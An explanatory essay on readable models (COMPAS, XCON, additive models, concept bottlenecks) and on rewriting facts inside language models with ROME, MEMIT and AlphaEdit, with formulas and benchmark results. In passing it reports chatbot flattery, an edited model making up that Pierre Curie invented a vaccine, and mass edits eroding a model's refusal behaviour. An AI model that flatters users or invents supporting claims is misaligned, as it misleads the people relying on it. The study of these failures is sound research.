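This procedure should return the second largest city in France, but it sorts the cities in ascending order and so returns the second smallest. The same mistake appears in the sample explanation the agent would give and in the sample lesson where a user teaches the procedure. A reader who notices it can change one word and know what will happen for every country, which nobody can do with the weights of a language model. Yet two researchers made this trivial mistake three times in a position paper about readable procedures. They also suggest reusing the same sequence on a bus to find the second stop after the current one. That task needs ascending order, so an editor who corrected the shared sequence for cities would make it return the wrong stop.

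*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for readable models in courts, hospitals and other places where a wrong prediction can do serious harm. Rudin criticises the common practice of keeping an opaque model and training a second model to explain it. An explanation that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong in the other 10 percent, and even perfect agreement would not show that both models use the same inputs. For example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin discusses, so an explanation model could imitate the predictions fairly well using race. Deleting race from the explanation model would not change the original model's predictions, because the original never used race.

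Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS does. A defendant's lawyer could check it by hand. A judge could also see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores this too, but many judges probably don't know that.

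### Ten thousand readable rules

Three rules are easy to check. The best-documented case of a system with thousands of rules is XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its computers. Customers ordered from a long list of parts, and some orders lacked essential components or combined incompatible parts. XCON completed each order and worked out where everything went in the cabinets. Its knowledge consisted of rules, each listing conditions and the actions to take when all the conditions were met.

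Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes how DEC took over R1 from Carnegie Mellon University, where John McDermott and his associates had developed it. The system had about 750 rules when it arrived in 1980. Although each rule was readable, the DEC engineers assigned to maintain the system needed about a year and much help from the university before they could manage alone. They did not know the programming language or, for the most part, AI. DEC later set up a training programme for maintainers of such systems, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

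Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly twelve every working day. They judged its performance satisfactory but found it increasingly difficult to change. Wright (1993) says the most serious drawback of the approach is the effort of keeping the rules up to date, consistent and valid. Much of this work was updating XCON to match changes in DEC's products rather than correcting faults, since 40 to 50 percent of its product knowledge went out of date each year.

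A maintainer can understand every line of a rule and still not know when it will act, because that depends on what other rules have already done. *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of course notes from the University of Auckland, translates into English a rule that decides whether a certain type of disk drive can go into a certain type of cabinet. The rule has fourteen conditions and five actions, and several of the conditions concern neither the disk nor the cabinet. One requires that no disk on a different connection is still waiting for a place, so the rule cannot act until other rules have dealt with those disks. Another prevents it from acting until the free disk spaces in another kind of cabinet have run out.

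By September 1988 there were 10,129 rules, according to the same notes. The number of rules had grown about fourteenfold since 1980, but the number of possible pairs of rules had grown about 180-fold, from 281,000 to 51 million. The rules in most pairs could never interact, because each rule applied only at one step of the process, but someone making a change still had to know which ones could.

DEC responded with a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit" (R1 was XCON's original name). Its designers wanted to state the order of the steps explicitly instead of hiding it among the conditions, so that a rule about disks would mostly concern disks. They seem to have identified the right problem, but Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while DEC was still writing the new version, so their paper cannot show whether changes became safer in practice.

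Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, reviewed tools for keeping such systems correct and found that many relied on the assumption that if people express knowledge at a high enough level, its flaws will be obvious and quick to fix. He disputes this, and one of his examples comes from research on how nerves and glands affect each other. Researchers encoded published theories from that field, then used a program to check whether each theory could explain the data its authors had published in support of it. The program found errors that nobody had noticed, although the theories were explicit and had passed peer review.

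DEC estimated that XCON saved about 40 million dollars a year, and its maintainers kept correcting it as thousands of rules changed. They could find the rule that mentioned a product and rewrite it. Readable structure was supposed to let them predict the effects of a change, but as the number of rules grew, they could no longer tell from reading a rule how changing it would affect the others.

### Additive models and the asthma problem

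One way to avoid such interactions is to forbid them. A *generalised additive model* gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. For a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying, with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that the model learns from data. A doctor can look at these curves, one of which might show risk rising with age and another the effect of blood pressure.

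In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model of this kind, with a few terms for pairs of inputs, on records of pneumonia patients. It predicted deaths about as well as much less readable methods. It also rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than patients without it, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals knew of the danger and often sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

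The problem first came up in the 1990s, when a rule-learning program produced a rule that asthma lowers risk. Researchers on that project had also trained a neural network, which was more accurate than their logistic regression (0.86 against 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). They could delete the asthma rule from the rule-based model, but they decided against using the network on patients because nobody could tell what other similar mistakes it had learned.

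In an additive model, the effect of deleting the asthma term follows from the formula. Adding an amount Δ to one curve at some value changes the log-odds by exactly Δ for everyone with that value and for nobody else. Suppose asthma contributes −0.4 (an invented figure) and the editor sets it to zero. The predicted odds of death for every asthma patient are then multiplied by e^0.4, or about 1.49, so a patient whose predicted risk was 10 percent now has a predicted risk of 14.2 percent. The editor can run this calculation for every patient on file before making the change, whereas no internal edit to a language model has effects that are nearly as predictable.

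*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for making such edits. Users can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it or force it to rise steadily. The tool shows how accuracy changes, overall and for the patients affected, and which characteristics those patients tend to share. It also keeps a history of edits, where users record their reasons and can undo changes. Seven data scientists who tried it found it easy to use and suited to their work. Their responses are encouraging about the interface, but they don't show whether the data scientists would choose the right edits.

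Choosing them can be hard even when the arithmetic is exact, because a curve means less than it seems to when inputs go together. Imagine that every asthma patient in the records uses an inhaler and nobody else does. The data then fix only the sum of the two contributions, say −0.4, and training could split it in any of these ways:

| Asthma term | Inhaler term | Total before the edit | Total after the editor sets asthma to zero |
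|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

All three models make identical predictions for every patient in the records. In the middle row, the edit removes only half of the fault. In the bottom row, the asthma term looks medically sensible, so an editor would probably leave it alone, and deleting it would make asthma patients look even safer. Real inputs seldom overlap perfectly, but many measurements in hospital records partly duplicate one another. Deleting the asthma input and retraining does not solve the problem either, because the model can learn the same pattern from the inhaler data.

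The editor also can't use a test score to find the right value. The asthma patients in the records did die less often, so correcting the model makes it less accurate on those records. The right value depends on what would happen to asthma patients who did not get intensive care, and the records contain few of them. A readable model shows the editor where that knowledge is needed, but the editor has to get it from another source.

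### Correcting a concept

Additive models suit inputs that already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. The inputs to an image classifier are pixels, and a curve for a single pixel would be uninformative. *Concept bottleneck models* try to solve this by having an opaque network first estimate a list of concepts that people have named. A simpler stage then works out the answer from those estimates alone.

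Suppose such a model has to decide whether a photograph shows an American goldfinch or a yellow warbler. Let b be its estimate that the bird has a yellow breast and w its estimate that it has black wings, both between 0 and 1. With invented weights, the final stage might compute:

goldfinch score = 2b + 3w

warbler score = 2b + 1

In a badly lit photograph, the network estimates b = 0.9 and w = 0.2. The goldfinch scores 2.4 and the warbler 2.8, so the model answers "warbler". A birdwatcher sees that the wings are black and changes w to 1. The goldfinch now scores 4.8, and the answer changes to "goldfinch". The birdwatcher doesn't need to know anything about neural networks to make this correction, and can calculate from the formula beforehand that it will be enough.

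In the terms used for language models, this is an edit to an activation, and it affects only one photograph. The next goldfinch in bad light will get the same wrong estimate, because the fault lies in the network that processes the pixels, which is as opaque as any other network. An editor can also change the weights of the final stage. This affects every photograph, and anyone can calculate how, but it won't make the network recognise black wings in shadow.

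Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested these corrections in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, using photographs of 200 bird species with 112 named attributes and knee X-rays with ten clinical findings. They simulated an expert by replacing the model's estimates with the true values. On the X-rays, where the task was to grade the severity of arthritis, correcting two findings reduced the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the birds, but that test was easier than it looks because the experimenters gave every bird of a species the same attributes. The "true" values therefore described the typical member of the species, even when the photograph hid the wings, and a full set of them nearly identifies the species.

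How the two stages are trained affects how much a model benefits from correction. Koh and colleagues trained some models with both stages together and others with the final stage trained separately on true concepts. On the bird task, joint training gave the lower error before any correction, 19.9 percent against 24.0. But an expert's corrections helped the separately trained models more, since their final stage had learned from true concepts rather than from the network's own estimates.

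A model's concept estimates can carry more information than their labels suggest. A joint model could learn to give "black wings" an estimate of 0.91 for one black-winged species and 0.96 for another. Its answers would be right and the concept would look right, but the final stage would be telling the species apart by a difference that has nothing to do with wings. A person who corrects both estimates to 1 would then remove the information the model relied on. Researchers call this passing of extra information *leakage*. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found that it can occur even when the first stage learns its concepts without reference to the final task. Rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 removes much of the extra information. When the named concepts aren't enough for the task, which is what causes leakage, rounding also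 lowers accuracy.

The shortage of concepts is much worse for language, because no list covers everything a text can be about. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a text generator two sets of internal units, one for named concepts and one for everything else. Setting the unit for sports news, for example, makes the model write sports news. At first the unnamed units also carried information about the named concepts, so changing a concept often failed to change the text. The researchers added a training step that penalises this duplication, and control improved markedly. The generator's concepts were still few and broad, such as the topic of a news item or whether a review is positive. The researchers also built classifiers with longer lists of concepts. When they deleted "overpriced" from a classifier of restaurant reviews, it changed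 its rating of some reviews from negative to positive, as it should if price was the complaint.

In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) extended the design to models of up to 3 billion weights that write protein sequences instead of sentences. Changing a concept shifted the corresponding property of the generated proteins about three times as far as other methods of control did, and the models' general performance was comparable to that of ordinary protein models. Proteins are a favourable subject because software can compute labels for many of their properties, which nobody can do for a quality of writing such as tact.

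Any list of concepts poses a problem for oversight because somebody has to write it before the fault appears. A chatbot's list might well include "flattery" today, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have added "goblins" before 2025. A habit that nobody anticipated would end up in the unnamed units, where an overseer is no better off than with an ordinary network. *Weight-sparse transformers*, language models in which training forces most weights to zero, are designed to be readable without such a list.

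### Do people catch more errors when they can read the model?

So far, the corrections have mostly come from researchers, or from simulated experts who are always right. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary users in a series of preregistered experiments, in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's short formula, with a weight for each feature, and others saw only its prediction. Some models used two features and others eight, but they were functionally identical, so any difference in what participants did came from what they had seen.

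People who saw the clear model with two features were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely. When the model made a large mistake on an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the error than people who could not. The experimenters suspect information overload, in which participants busy with the formula gave less attention to the apartment. The participants were paid online volunteers with little at stake, and a trained valuer might do better. Still, the experiment distinguishes between predicting a model's answer and recognising when that answer is wrong, two abilities that advocates of readable models tend to treat as one.

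Participants in that study could only overrule the model, whereas Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, let people rewrite it. They gave 43 university students small decision trees (rules arranged as a flowchart) for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Fifteen students could only read the rules, fourteen could edit them by hand, and the other fourteen could also ask an AI tool to improve their edits. For each task, the students tried to predict the model's answers in twenty cases.

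To make the students and the model disagree, the experimenters split each dataset into two parts with different patterns, trained the model on one part and gave the students a guideline based on the other. An edit that followed the guideline should therefore improve the model on data where the guideline held, but might make it worse on the data it was trained on. The figures below are percentages, and those for prediction were measured while the rules were visible.

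| Measure | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student predicts the model's answer, incomes | 77.1 | 87.5 | 91.9 |
| Student predicts the model's answer, house prices | 61.9 | 89.6 | 87.6 |
| Student predicts the model's answer, heart disease | 74.4 | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| Model's accuracy on data that fit the guideline | 49.5 | 71.4 | 75.7 |
| Model's accuracy on data like its training data | 78.9 | 59.8 | 69.9 |

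People who edited the model predicted its behaviour clearly better than those who only read it. Part of the reason is that the editors were predicting rules they had written themselves, while the readers were predicting someone else's, so the gap does not purely reflect better understanding of the same model. Students who edited also brought the model closer to the guideline, although the editing condition had no statistically significant overall effect on accuracy against the guideline. Editing by hand lowered accuracy on the original data by 19 points, and editing with AI help lowered it by 9. Judged by specificity, these are large losses for a flowchart with at most sixteen endpoints and four or five inputs.

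Comments from the fourteen students who edited by hand suggest why. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over rules that scored better, and one said that the more she focused on accuracy, "the less I used logic". Many struggled to choose cut-off values, such as for normal blood pressure, and some made several rounds of small changes before giving up and starting again. The students were not doctors or estate agents, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that experts may edit differently. They also warn that a confident user can write a mistaken belief into the model.

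Editing compared well with retraining in the heart-disease task. Students editing the model with AI help took 3.4 minutes. Ordinary training needed 148 newly labelled cases to match their result, which would take about 16 minutes to label at an assumed 6.6 seconds each. This supports Burges and colleagues' complaint that retraining is a clumsy way to correct a model, at least when the model is small and the person already has the right rule in mind.

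The students edited a flowchart, which was a readable copy of the small neural network that gave the answers. The system rebuilt the network from the flowchart after each change. Rudin's warning about explanations applies to any such copy. Here the copy and the network agreed in about 97 percent of cases, and the remaining disagreement had no clear effect on how the edits turned out. Such close agreement is much easier to achieve with a network of a few hundred units at most than with a chatbot.

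### The dispute over accuracy

If readable models always performed as well as opaque ones, there would be little reason to use opaque ones for anything important. Rudin calls it a myth that more interpretable models are *necessarily* less accurate. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows methods performing worse the easier they are to explain. The chart isn't based on data, and its axes have no units.

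Her own evidence comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text trouble reports and accounting data on cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, different algorithms performed within 1 percent of one another. The larger gains came when the researchers could see what a model was doing, recognised errors in the data or in their own assumptions, and prepared the data again. In that situation readability improves accuracy because it lets people find mistakes. The pneumonia model is a similar case.

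Rudin limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as tables whose columns a person has chosen and named, though some who repeat it are less careful. For images, she argues only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Koh and colleagues' results are consistent with this narrower claim. Their readable models graded knee X-rays slightly better than a standard network, but the best of them misidentified birds in 19.9 percent of cases, compared with 17.5 percent for the standard network. The ten clinical findings used for the X-rays apparently capture most of what matters about an arthritic knee, but the 112 attributes used for the birds miss some of what distinguishes the 200 species.

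The argument is much weaker for open-ended language. Wahde and Virgolin concede that it is far from clear whether systems built on their principles could perform as well as opaque ones, and they would allow an opaque model to interpret what the user says. Burges and colleagues presented their classifier as a search for the point at which simple readable methods fail. XCON needed ten thousand rules to configure one company's computers, while a chatbot has to discuss computers, pneumonia and birds in the same conversation, and no one has written or learned a set of readable rules that can do so. Rudin had never come across a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, but the problems she lists are predictions about parole, patients, loans and power cables, which differ from the task of answering whatever a user types.

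### Readable and opaque systems on the five tests

The table compares the readable systems with an edited language model, such as the Llama model in which Shapira and colleagues set a thousand weights to zero to reduce flattery.

| | Rules | Additive model | Concept bottleneck model | Edited language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | High for the case the rule describes | Exact for the chosen curve, though a correlated input may keep the fault alive | Good for named concepts, weaker where information leaks | Partial: Llama still gave in to users in over a third of cases |
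| Generality | Covers whatever meets the rule's conditions | Everyone with the edited value | One input for a corrected concept, all inputs for a change to the final stage | Held for new wordings, but not for praise of users' work |
| Specificity | Good in small sets, uncertain in large ones | Exact for people without the edited value | Good if the concepts carry only their own meaning | Made the model harder to correct |
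| Durability | Lasts until another rule interferes or the facts change | Lasts until someone retrains on the same data | A corrected concept lasts for one input | Varies widely between methods in tests on edited facts |
| Foreseeability | Good for one rule, poor for thousands | Exact for predictions, less so for whether they will be right | Exact after the concepts, poor before them | Direction of the main effect, from an estimate |
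| Accuracy | Equal to simple statistics on narrow tasks | Close to the best on tables of meaningful data | From slightly better to several points worse | Close to the unedited model on standard tests |
| Range of tasks | One at a time | Predictions from tables | Tasks with a known list of concepts | Almost anything in text |

The main strength of readable systems is that people can foresee what an edit will do, and this is easiest with additive models. No curve in an additive model can influence another, so people can compute the effect of changing one. For the same reason, a pure additive model cannot represent a drug that helps young patients and harms old ones. XCON's rules could influence one another, which let them handle a complicated job but made the effect of a change hard to foresee. A designer who wants the range of a language model and the predictability of an additive one has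 to find out how much interaction the task needs, and so far nobody has found a readable form for most of what language requires.

A hospital or court that buys a risk score can therefore reasonably insist on a readable one, and should ask for a reason if the vendor refuses. It would still need people to check the answers against the patient or the case, because seeing the formula doesn't replace that check. The company with a flattering chatbot can't buy a readable alternative, so its engineers have to work on the opaque network they already have. They can most easily tell whether an edit did what they intended by testing it on statements that are either true or false.

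## Can a single fact be rewritten inside a language model?

Researchers usually describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in" and "Seattle". To edit the fact, they pick a new object, such as "Paris", and try to make the model answer as if the tower stood there. They often choose a false object because the model is unlikely to have learned it in training. If the model says Paris after the edit, the edit is probably responsible.

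### How ROME writes a fact

The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It changes a single matrix, the W in the MLP's correction x ← x + Wh. ROME treats the whole list of neuron activations h as a key, and the vector Wh as the value that W returns for it. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value encodes what the model has learned about it.

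An edit takes three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, k*. The editor puts 50 short random texts in front of "Space Needle", records h at the last token of the name each time, and averages the results. The layer comes from causal tracing, an experiment that damages the subject's name in the input and looks for internal states that bring the answer back.
2. Compute the new value, v*. The editor substitutes a trial vector for the MLP's output at that token and adjusts it until the model completes the sentence with "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. No weights change in this step.
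3. Write the pair into the matrix, so that k* now returns v*.

The third step uses a formula:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

W is the original matrix and W′ the edited one. The difference v* − Wk* is the value the editor wants minus the value the matrix returns now. C is a matrix, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, that summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that W′k* equals v*. Λ is therefore a column, and multiplying it by a row gives a *rank-one* change to W. Of all the matrices that return v* for k*, W′ changes the values for the sampled keys least, measured by the sum of squared differences.

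### Where the side effects come from

The same formula shows what happens to any other key k:

W′k = Wk + s(v* − Wk*), where s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The number s measures how much k overlaps with the edited key. Every affected value moves along the same line, and s determines how far. In a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). The gap is then (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so the rows of W′ are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

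| Key | Overlap s | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a similar subject | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The similar subject, which might be another landmark in Seattle, receives 80 percent of the change, although the edit was not meant to affect it. C can reduce this side effect, but only by shifting it to other keys. Suppose the key (0.8, 0.6) is so common that it makes up nearly all of the sample behind C. The formula then barely changes that key's value, but the value for (0, 1), which was previously unaffected, moves to about (1.33, −0.33).

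The edit can also damage other facts about the Space Needle. The key depends mainly on the subject's name, so the model retrieves the same value whether it is asked about the tower's city, height or architect. The new value has to contain all of this information, and only the penalty in step 2 protects it. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for making several edits to one subject. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method's overall score fell from 67.3 percent after 20 successive edits to 59.2 percent after 40.

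An editor can calculate s in advance for any subject she thinks to check. This lets her predict the output of one matrix, but not what later layers do with it.

### Editing many facts

ROME writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT, which works out a small change for each fact and spreads these changes over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update for each layer as

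Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the matrix added to W, the columns of K are the keys of all the facts being edited, and the columns of M are their target values. ROME makes the value for k* exactly v*, whereas MEMIT balances fitting the new facts against preserving the old ones. With the single fact in the example above, MEMIT moves the value for k* only halfway to v*, to (0.5, 0.5). The value for the similar subject also moves half as far as before, to (0.4, 1).

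AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to avoid this trade-off. It takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions that these keys do not use, and confines the edit to those directions. If K₀ holds the protected keys and P is the matrix that removes every other direction from the edit, then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the matrix returns the same values for the protected facts as before. In the two-dimensional example, protecting (0.8, 0.6) leaves one direction free, which is enough to write the new fact at the expense of the key (0, 1). Protecting (0, 1) as well leaves no free direction, and no edit is possible.

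Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but the keys for 100,000 facts would normally use all of them at least slightly. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if the protected keys use it very little. The guarantee is thus approximate, and it does not cover facts outside the sample.

An older approach prepares the network for editing before anyone finds a fault. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, corrected a mistake with a few ordinary training steps on that one input. During the original training, they repeatedly simulated such corrections and penalised the network whenever a correction failed or changed its answers to other inputs. In a test with small photographs, a correction shifted the overall error rate by an average of 1.77 points in a normally trained network and 0.86 points in one given editable training. The two networks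 were about equally accurate before correction. Nobody needs to know where a fact is stored to use this method, but developers have to train or fine-tune the network in advance, which made training about two and a half times slower in the photograph experiment.

### What the first scores measured

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that they compiled for the purpose. They edited GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, one fact at a time, and checked specificity on similar subjects, which should have kept their old answers. The results for 7,500 statements, in percent, made a strong case for the method:

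| | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME matched fine-tuning on efficacy and did far better on specificity, but the scoring was lenient. An edit counted as successful if the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one, even if it would have output something else. A model that assigned probabilities at random would score about 50 on all three measures.

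In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well edited models answer questions normally. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question sets and used edits to correct the ones a model had got wrong. Earlier evaluations had reported a success rate of about 96 percent, but Yang and colleagues measured an average of 38.5 percent across six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat. Fine-tuning reached 61.1 percent, ROME 58.5 and MEMIT 55.2, but GRACE, which keeps its edits in an added module, reached only 1.2.

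Much of the gap came from a practice called *teacher forcing*. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the tester supplies "Wilhelm", whatever the model wrote, and checks whether it predicts "Conrad" next. An early mistake therefore can't affect later predictions. The tester also stops the model once it has produced as many tokens as the right answer contains. Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions, removing these aids one after another. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are percentages.

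| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original style of test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Another model judges the answer, instead of a count of matching tokens | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| The model writes until it stops by itself | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

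The last change lowered scores the most, because edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One repeated Röntgen's name over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Counting such answers as failures is strict, but users would see the whole answer. Under these conditions, all three methods scored within three points of one another.

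### Does the model draw the consequences?

If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France, and a list of Seattle's landmarks should no longer include it. Cohen and colleagues (2024) called such consequences *ripple effects* and built a set of test questions about them. ROME's design gives little reason to expect an edit to produce them. Step 2 looks for a vector that makes "Paris" a likely completion of one kind of sentence, and it does not compute what else would then be true. A question that starts from Paris, such as which landmarks it has, uses the key for Paris, which the edit did not target. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* accordingly treats "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as two separate edits.

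Edits can also have unintended consequences. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, a fabricated claim that fits the new profession.

Tests on newer models confirm that edits fail most often on implied facts. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to make a long series of edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then let the model answer freely. It gave the new answer to 69.5 percent of the edited questions and 55.5 percent of the paraphrases, but correctly answered only 8.6 percent of the questions about implied facts.

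For comparison, Ren and colleagues tested a method called SCR, which leaves the weights unchanged, stores the new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. On a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SCR got 45.3 percent of the implied facts right after the whole series of edits, against 7.6 percent for AlphaEdit and 4.4 percent for the unedited model. Even with the new fact in the prompt, the model missed more than half of the consequences, so weight editing is not the only source of the difficulty. SCR also makes answers slower, because it has to search for facts and read a longer prompt each time.

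Reasoning models pose a further problem because they write out intermediate steps before answering. Ren and colleagues found cases in which the edit produced the correct next token, but the model's subsequent reasoning returned to the outdated fact. In other cases, the model made up a plausible explanation for the new fact.

An edited model may also give the new answer in one format and the old answer in another. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of three recent methods, then asked multiple-choice questions whose options included both the old and new answers. The figures are percentages.

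| | New answer in free text | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 |

Gu and colleagues call this mismatch *surface compliance* and conclude that the model has not really changed its memory. That may go too far, since a multiple-choice answer is also behaviour and is not inherently better evidence of what the model "believes" than a free-text answer. But two of the three methods clearly failed to generalise, and testing only free-text answers would have missed this.

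The edits were also easy to override. When the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer only 5.9 percent of the time. A chatbot that searches the web could therefore go back to the old answer if it found an out-of-date page.

### What happens after thousands of edits

A company that corrects facts as complaints arrive will edit the same model repeatedly, and each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already changed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested repeated editing on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. As the edits accumulated, both ROME and MEMIT increasingly disturbed neighbouring facts. Both also overwrote their own earlier edits, though MEMIT overwrote only about a third as many as ROME.

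The decline was much faster with realistic answers. After 1,000 single edits, Yang and colleagues found that ROME's success rate was 0.1 percent on each of three models, and MEMIT's was at most 0.2 percent. MEMIT did better when it wrote all 1,000 facts in one batch, but no method they tested in batches reached 30 percent. The damage also extends to reasoning. Ren and colleagues report that ten ROME edits lowered a reasoning model's average accuracy on reasoning tests by 2.7 points, and a hundred reduced it almost to zero.

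AlphaEdit was a response to this collapse, and it helped considerably. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. On CounterFact's lenient measure, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 percent on the edited statements. ROME scored 64.4 and MEMIT 65.7, not far above chance. The model edited with AlphaEdit also kept its scores on six general language tests up to 3,000 edits. However, the share of similar subjects that kept their old answers fell from 89.5 to 67.9 percent, even though the method is designed to leave other facts unchanged.

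Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the experiment in their *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and obtained nearly the same scores for 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table gives their CounterFact results in percent for edited statements, paraphrases and similar subjects, in that order.

| Edits | Llama-3-8B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 / 11 / 89 | 16 / 18 / 83 |
| 2,000 | 99 / 93 / 69 | 100 / 96 / 76 |
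| 5,000 | 49 / 50 / 49 | 48 / 49 / 51 |
| 10,000 | 69 / 61 / 53 | 98 / 90 / 62 |

At 5,000 edits, both models scored about as well as random probabilities would. Oddly, GPT-J then recovered almost completely after 5,000 more edits, which Suresh and Hariharan say may be an artefact of the evaluation. But the general tests also suggest that Llama-3-8B declined. Its score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its ability to distinguish requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound alarming held until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply. An operator who only corrected facts could therefore weaken a model's safety behaviour without meaning to.

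One possible explanation is that AlphaEdit runs out of free directions, as in the two-dimensional example, but nobody has shown this. Ren and colleagues offer a more general explanation. A model's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio between the most and least used directions was more than 100 million to one. Even a small change from an edit in a little-used direction can exceed anything the model normally produces there, and the changes add up over repeated edits. For ROME, larger distortions of this kind were associated with worse scores (rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.91). For AlphaEdit, they found no significant correlation. They present their explanation as a testable hypothesis.

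How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's architecture. Suresh and Hariharan got 99.8 percent on edited statements with Qwen2.5-3B but only 45 percent with Gemma-2-2B. They suspect the cause is an extra step in Gemma that rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. AlphaEdit's calculations assume the output is added unchanged.

Editing a fact back does not fully restore it. Gu and colleagues wrote 1,000 facts into a model, replaced them with false versions, and then wrote the originals back in. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the intended answer 79.4 percent of the time after the first round but only 56.8 percent after the third. Rolling back to saved weights would restore the model exactly, but it would also remove every useful edit made since those weights were saved.

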